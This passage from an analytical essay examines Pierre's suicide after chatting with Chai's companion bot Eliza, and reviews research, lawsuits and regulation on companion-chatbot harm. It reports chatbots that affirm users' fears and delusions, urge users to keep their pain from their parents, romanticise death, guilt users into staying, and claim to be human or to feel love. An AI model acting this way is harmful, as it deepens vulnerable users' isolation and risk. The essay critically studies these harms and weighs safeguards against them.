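The trial is also relevant to the dispute over what users believe. After a month with a warmer version, people's belief that AI is conscious was about 5 points higher than after a month with a colder one, although most still thought it was not. A single session had no such effect. People may therefore come to believe that a chatbot has a mind through long use, and may not need that belief to start using one.

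Fang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Voice makes a chatbot more human-like, but with time spent held constant, people who used either voice became slightly less dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. These advantages faded with heavy use. The two trials may disagree because Kirk and colleagues changed what the chatbot wrote about itself and the user, while Fang and colleagues changed mainly how it sounded. Fang and colleagues' text version also produced more empathetic replies than either voice. Kirk and colleagues' trial is the better comparison for Pierre's case, because he typed to Eliza.

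Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier could have led them to use the chatbot more. It is similarly unclear whether Pierre's isolation was a cause or a result of his chatbot use. Most participants were also very different from Pierre. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and their mean score for dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

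Guingrich and Graziano studied who anthropomorphises a chatbot. Lonelier people were no more likely to do so, but people who said they wanted company or support were, with a correlation of 0.40. People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. A separate questionnaire on social health showed no such link, so the benefit may have been more perceived than real. People also attributed some mental qualities to the word games, so we should be cautious about what these questionnaires measure.

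There is some evidence of benefits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped prevent suicides. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month. All three trials recruited from the general public, so they could easily have missed a large benefit to a few very lonely people or a large harm to a few people who were ill.

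### The feedback loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user voices a fear, and the chatbot, trained on what people like to hear, affirms it. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the fear more firmly. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its next reply builds on both the stronger fear and its own earlier affirmation. The user's belief that the chatbot is a real companion can grow in the same way. As the user withdraws from other people, fewer people are left to question the fear or the belief.

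This fits the La Libre journalist's summary of the logs, but the few published messages cannot show whether Pierre's beliefs grew step by step with Eliza's replies.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea on two copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. One played an employee with a set degree of paranoia about an event at work, and the other played the chatbot. In more than 300 ten-turn conversations, each copy's paranoia increased the other's. However, the researchers also set the chatbot's behavior, and in some runs they set it to reinforce paranoia. The experiment shows that this feedback loop can occur between two programs, but the researchers accept that it provides little evidence about human minds.

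They also acknowledge that direct evidence for the weakest part of the theory, the claim that anthropomorphism makes people more likely to change their beliefs, "is limited". They cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious did. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' findings about friendly style. Anthropomorphism may better explain why people become attached to a chatbot than why they believe it.

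Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues used Pierre's case as test material in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). They took 18 reported cases of harm and used GPT-5 to turn each into 120 fictional scenarios, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. GPT-5 then wrote the users' messages, following clinical descriptions of how a condition gets worse. Four language models answered the messages, and a fifth, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

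They filed Pierre under psychosis, although no published source reports a diagnosis. In their summary, "psychiatrists" held the chatbot partly responsible, but La Libre mentioned only one. In the psychosis scenarios, about half of the replies that made any difference made matters worse. Across all the conditions, GPT-5's replies helped about 87% of the time on average, compared with about 26% for Euryale, a model that people often use for companion and role-playing apps. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the judge was a model from the same company, but Euryale also did much worse than the other two models. Over the first four stages of a worsening condition, replies on average became more helpful as users' distress grew more explicit. In the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had, three of the four models did much worse.

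GPT-5 had written the simulated users' messages in advance, so the users could not respond to the models' replies and grew sicker even after an excellent one. The study can therefore show which models write dangerous things to a person in crisis, but not whether the replies change what anybody believes or does. It also cannot show dependence, since a simulated user never decides whether to come back.

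### Conversations outside the laboratory

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six commercial companion apps, including Chai, replied to 1,200 farewells. More than a third of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger kept them chatting more than enjoyment did, which resembles the difference between wanting and liking in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

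Users' attachment is clearest when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. Replika's users reported distress when the company changed their companions' behaviour in 2023, as did some ChatGPT users when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Those who complain in public are probably the most attached. Their grief shows that they valued the chatbot, and it may have helped them. Kirk and colleagues observed a milder reaction in ordinary volunteers. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used one only once.

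The closest parallels to Pierre's conversations come from lawsuits against OpenAI over the suicides of Adam Raine, 16, and Zane Shamblin, 23, who both died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Narrative researchers Roine and colleagues analysed the excerpts in the legal complaints and found that ChatGPT wrote like a devoted friend who was physically present, with assurances like "I'm still here". It told Raine that it was wise for now not to open up to his mother about his pain, and told Shamblin that he did not have to answer his parents' messages. Near the end, it described death as a fitting close to a story. Pierre's logs contain the same mixture of intimacy, rivalry with the family and romanticised death, although ChatGPT was a general assistant and Eliza a companion chatbot.

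Roine and colleagues call this way of writing "affirmative narration" and argue that chatbots learned it because companies train them to maximise engagement, but a transcript cannot establish that cause. They explain that a language model continues whatever pattern it finds in the conversation. This alone could turn a user's dark story into a darker one. They also acknowledge that the lawyers chose the excerpts to support their case. The lawyers had little reason to include replies that urged either young man to get help. The analysis does not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

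Roine and colleagues also discuss Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whom ChatGPT persuaded, over three weeks in May 2025, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Brooks kept asking whether it was real, and each time ChatGPT gave him a new reason to go on, the last being a claim that a security agency was probably watching him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that language models can produce convincing but false stories. His own doubts had not been enough while only ChatGPT, which had encouraged him, was answering them. Pierre had a family and a psychiatrist, but no published source reports whether he showed either of them what Eliza wrote.

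The small average effects in the trials are consistent with the terrible conversations in the lawsuits if serious harm is rare and affects people already in trouble. A trial with 2,000 volunteers would almost certainly miss a harm that affected, say, one user in 100,000. At that rate, 50 of the five million users Chai claimed would be harmed.

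## Proposals for safer companion chatbots and Chai's record

If chatbots seriously harm only a few users, a company cannot easily identify those users in advance. Most of the safeguards critics have proposed in response to Pierre's case would therefore change the product for everyone. The evidence for these safeguards is mostly indirect and comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

### Responding when a user mentions suicide

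In the last published exchange, nothing in Eliza's text discouraged Pierre or pointed him to help. SAICC complained in June 2023 that Chai's product had encouraged suicidal thoughts "rather than directing the user to help". Voinea and colleagues recommend software that recognises when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and then changes or interrupts the conversation.

When a user mentions suicide, a company can show a crisis message next to the chatbot's reply or replace the reply. The message is easy to add, but it leaves the dangerous text on the screen, and someone as attached as Pierre might well ignore anything that did not come from Eliza. Replacing the reply removes that text. In simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, GPT-5's replies helped far more often than those of Euryale, a model popular for role-play. This suggests that a company could make its replies much safer by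 switching models as soon as a user mentions suicide. Because the users were simulated, however, the results cannot establish whether the better replies would have saved anyone.

The main drawback of filters is false alarms. People write a lot of fiction on companion apps, and a filter that reacts to gloomy language will interrupt harmless stories. Filters also miss warning signs, and Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring software often misreads sarcasm, idiom and context. Pierre eventually wrote plainly that he wanted to die, which even a crude filter should catch. His earlier talk of sacrificing himself for the planet would have been harder to classify.

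California law now requires this safeguard. SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing text that encourages suicide, including referrals to crisis services. The law also lets injured users sue, and Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they therefore need not wait for a regulator to act. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 also require companion chatbots to provide crisis information.

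### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

SAICC wanted Chai to make it clearer that a computer was writing the messages. Krook argues that such transparency does not stop people from becoming attached. Pierre's case supports his argument, since Pierre had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot.

Krook's other evidence is uneven. He cites a persuasion experiment by Weiyan Shi and colleagues (2020), in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had identified it as a chatbot. This shows that a label can fail to register, but attachment in someone who has understood the label is a different problem. He also quotes an open letter that De Ketelaere, Dewitte and other academics published after Pierre's death. They argue that it is human nature to react emotionally to realistic interactions, even without wanting to. That is plausible, and Heti's guilt towards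 Eliza is a good example, but the letter is an argument, not a study. Krook also writes that labels may deepen users' trust in a system. If so, a label could make a chatbot's bad advice more persuasive.

Disclosure can still be useful. A clear explanation of how Chai's bots worked might have kept De Ketelaere and the family from suspecting that a person was typing. SAICC had asked for such an explanation, along with warnings about false, sexual and violent messages. Both would tell users more than a label reading "AI".

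Some bots also claim to be human when users ask. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking characters on the companion app Character.AI in November 2026 whether they were human. One replied "Yes, I am", and a character based on Oscar Wilde claimed to be "quite human". Many users would recognise this as role-play, and Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up. But someone who asks sincerely needs a truthful answer from the chatbot itself. Voinea and colleagues suggest reminders at key moments in a conversation. These would interrupt the story, but they would help more than a notice that users soon stop seeing.

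Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled into thinking they are talking to a human. An app that openly sells AI friends could argue that it is exempt from both requirements because its customers already know. Pierre also knew that he was talking to a chatbot, so a notice would not have given him new information.

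### Claims of feelings and memories

Eliza's messages to Pierre included declarations of love, expressions of jealousy towards his wife, and claims to remember earlier conversations. Voinea and colleagues propose removing human-like traits such as first-person language and limiting personalisation and memory. A disclosure rule alone would not achieve this, because a bot can disclose that it is not human and still claim to feel. When Phillips asked a bot on the app Nastia whether it was human, it answered that it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive".

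Making chatbots colder is the proposal with the best experimental support. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became less attached to the colder chatbots, though the effects were small and the volunteers were not in crisis. The drawback is that people also felt less understood by the colder chatbots.

A ban on the word "I" would be clumsy, and even Weizenbaum's ELIZA used it. Companies could more easily forbid claims such as that the chatbot loves the user or is jealous of a spouse. They could also stop a bot from claiming memories it does not have, because they can check what text the model received. A real memory would make such claims true but would also make the relationship feel more continuous, which is why Voinea and colleagues want to limit memory.

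### Engagement training and heavy use

Chai trained its chatbots for engagement without taking into account whether a reply was good for the user. Voinea and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the risk of companion chatbots, but they do not propose limiting engagement training. Cheng and colleagues come closer to proposing a limit when they warn about training on users' approval.

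No study described so far has tested whether users fare better when a company gives up engagement training. A company that did so would lose some of the extra use that Chai measured in its own experiments. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) records that Chai now also uses a reward model to prevent harmful replies, and a "family friendly score" to penalise toxic ones during training. A company could keep engagement training but give such scores more weight whenever they conflict with engagement.

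Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Krook doubts the ban will prevent the kind of harm he sees in Pierre's case. It covers harm that builds up over time, but a chatbot can worsen someone's state over months through conversations that each look insignificant. A company could also argue that it wanted longer conversations and didn't intend to manipulate anyone. The Act separately protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The academics' open letter objected that everyone is vulnerable to manipulative chatbots. Pierre's case illustrates this concern, since he was a well-educated father who had become isolated and frightened.

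Watching for heavy use would address Pierre's increasing use of the chatbot over six weeks. Voinea and colleagues suggest showing users how often and how long they chat, much as phones report screen time. They also suggest considering time limits for minors and people at particular risk, and having companies search their data for signs of compulsive use. Character.AI told eSafety that it notified users under 18 after an hour. California requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break, but only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

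A company could easily find its heaviest users by counting their messages, but knowing how to help them is harder. Fang and colleagues did not test whether cutting down helps heavy users, and losing a companion can itself cause distress. Checking what people write for signs of dependence, as well as how long they write, also requires software or staff to read some very private conversations.

### Checking age

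Age checks address SAICC's complaint that minors of any age could use Chai, although it was supposedly available only from 17. SAICC argued that young people are especially easy to influence. Age checks would not have helped Pierre, who was in his thirties.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. Reliable age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age to an app that will hold their most intimate messages. But letting users simply declare their age has failed too. eSafety considers it inadequate, and Mills reports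 that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over its age checks.

A new Apple rule requires apps with a virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content" to carry a rating of at least 18+, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apple announced the rule on 2 November 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Developers have been able to declare such features since 16 November, and they must complete the declaration for every app by 12 January 2027.

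The definition in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* covers any persistent character that engages the user in romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". The Eliza in Pierre's logs fits this definition well, but a bot that offers only friendship does not, however intense the friendship becomes. The rating also depends on what developers declare, and it protects children only if the store checks ages. eSafety found that in 2025 Apple's age checks worked only when a parent had turned on parental controls, although Apple announced stricter checks for Australia in February 2026.

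### Why the company is responsible

All of these remedies assume that the company has a duty to protect its users from text that nobody at the company wrote. Voinea and colleagues defend that assumption by appealing to an ordinary duty of care, under which people are morally responsible for harm that their actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably careful person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

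Voinea and colleagues compare chatbot companies with other makers of fiction. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, but he could neither watch people read it nor change copies already sold. Game developers can study how people play and issue updates. A chatbot company has less control over the content than either, since users help to write the story, but it can monitor individual conversations and change the system at any time. Voinea and colleagues conclude that this continuing control makes the company more responsible than a novelist. They add that companies deliberately blur the line between fiction and reality, so the companies should expect some users to confuse the two.

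Voinea and colleagues argue that some dangers are foreseeable without monitoring, so a company would not reduce its responsibility for them by choosing not to monitor anyone. Chai's case supports this argument. Heti's transcripts, published in 2022, had already shown Eliza bringing up suicide. Chai could also have looked for such messages, since it was using its users' conversations as training data.

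The argument supports the duty to prevent harm better than it supports blame for Pierre's death, because blame also requires showing that the chatbot contributed to his death. Voinea and colleagues largely assume that it did when they open with the statement that Eliza encouraged him.

As a last resort, they propose that a company withdraw a chatbot that still causes grave and recurring harm after serious efforts to fix it. They would weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and the availability of safer alternatives.

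### Chai's safeguards since 2023

After learning of the death, Chai began showing a crisis message beneath the chat when users discussed unsafe topics. Reporters at De Standaard and at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, tried the app that spring. Motherboard's trial is especially useful because Chai had already announced the safeguard. When the reporter asked directly for help with suicide, the chatbot still produced very harmful content. Few users would ask so directly, but such requests are also the easiest to detect.

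SAICC emailed its complaint on 3 June 2023. Belgium had no safety standard for AI chatbots, so the group relied on the general duty to sell safe products and on European Commission guidelines. It asked Belgium's economy ministry to investigate and also complained to the country's data protection authority. In July 2024 Belgian authorities opened an investigation into Chai after a complaint from Dewitte, the KU Leuven researcher. No outcome appears to be public.

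In 2024, Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, created a companion on Chai and told it that he was tired of living. He wrote that September that it had encouraged him instead of discouraging him, and he asked whether Italy should block such services. A single conversation with a character he had set up himself is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it shows that the failure was still possible about 18 months after La Libre's report.

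eSafety's inquiry covered the whole service but tested none of it. In October 2025 the regulator required Chai and three other companies to answer questions about the previous three months, and it published its findings in March 2026.

| Subject | What eSafety found | What Chai told eSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Users who mention self-harm | Chai did not direct them to support when it detected self-harm in their messages | A different model takes over and gives "resources and de-escalation" |
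| Users below the minimum age | Chai took no action against them | It no longer offers free access in Australia |
| Signs of distress | Chai did not analyse the emotional tone of messages | Such analysis does not suit fiction, so it classifies what the user intends |
| Harmful replies | Chai did not check the output of one of its own models | An outside partner hosts that model and checks what users send to it |

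The two statements about self-harm conflict, and eSafety does not explain why. The reason may be timing, since Chai also said that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect such messages, and eSafety lists redirection among the changes that Chai had made or planned since receiving the notice. It is also unclear what happened to the crisis message from 2023. A few test conversations would have shown what users saw.

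Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on safety, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. It had confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide in the three months. That number is probably a poor measure of how often such conversations occurred, since a user in Pierre's state is unlikely to report the chatbot he relies on.

eSafety welcomed the end of free access in Australia. A subscription may keep out some children, but it does not verify anyone's age or make the replies safer. Chai had begun to require subscriptions in some countries in January 2026, and its founder gave rising computing costs as the reason.
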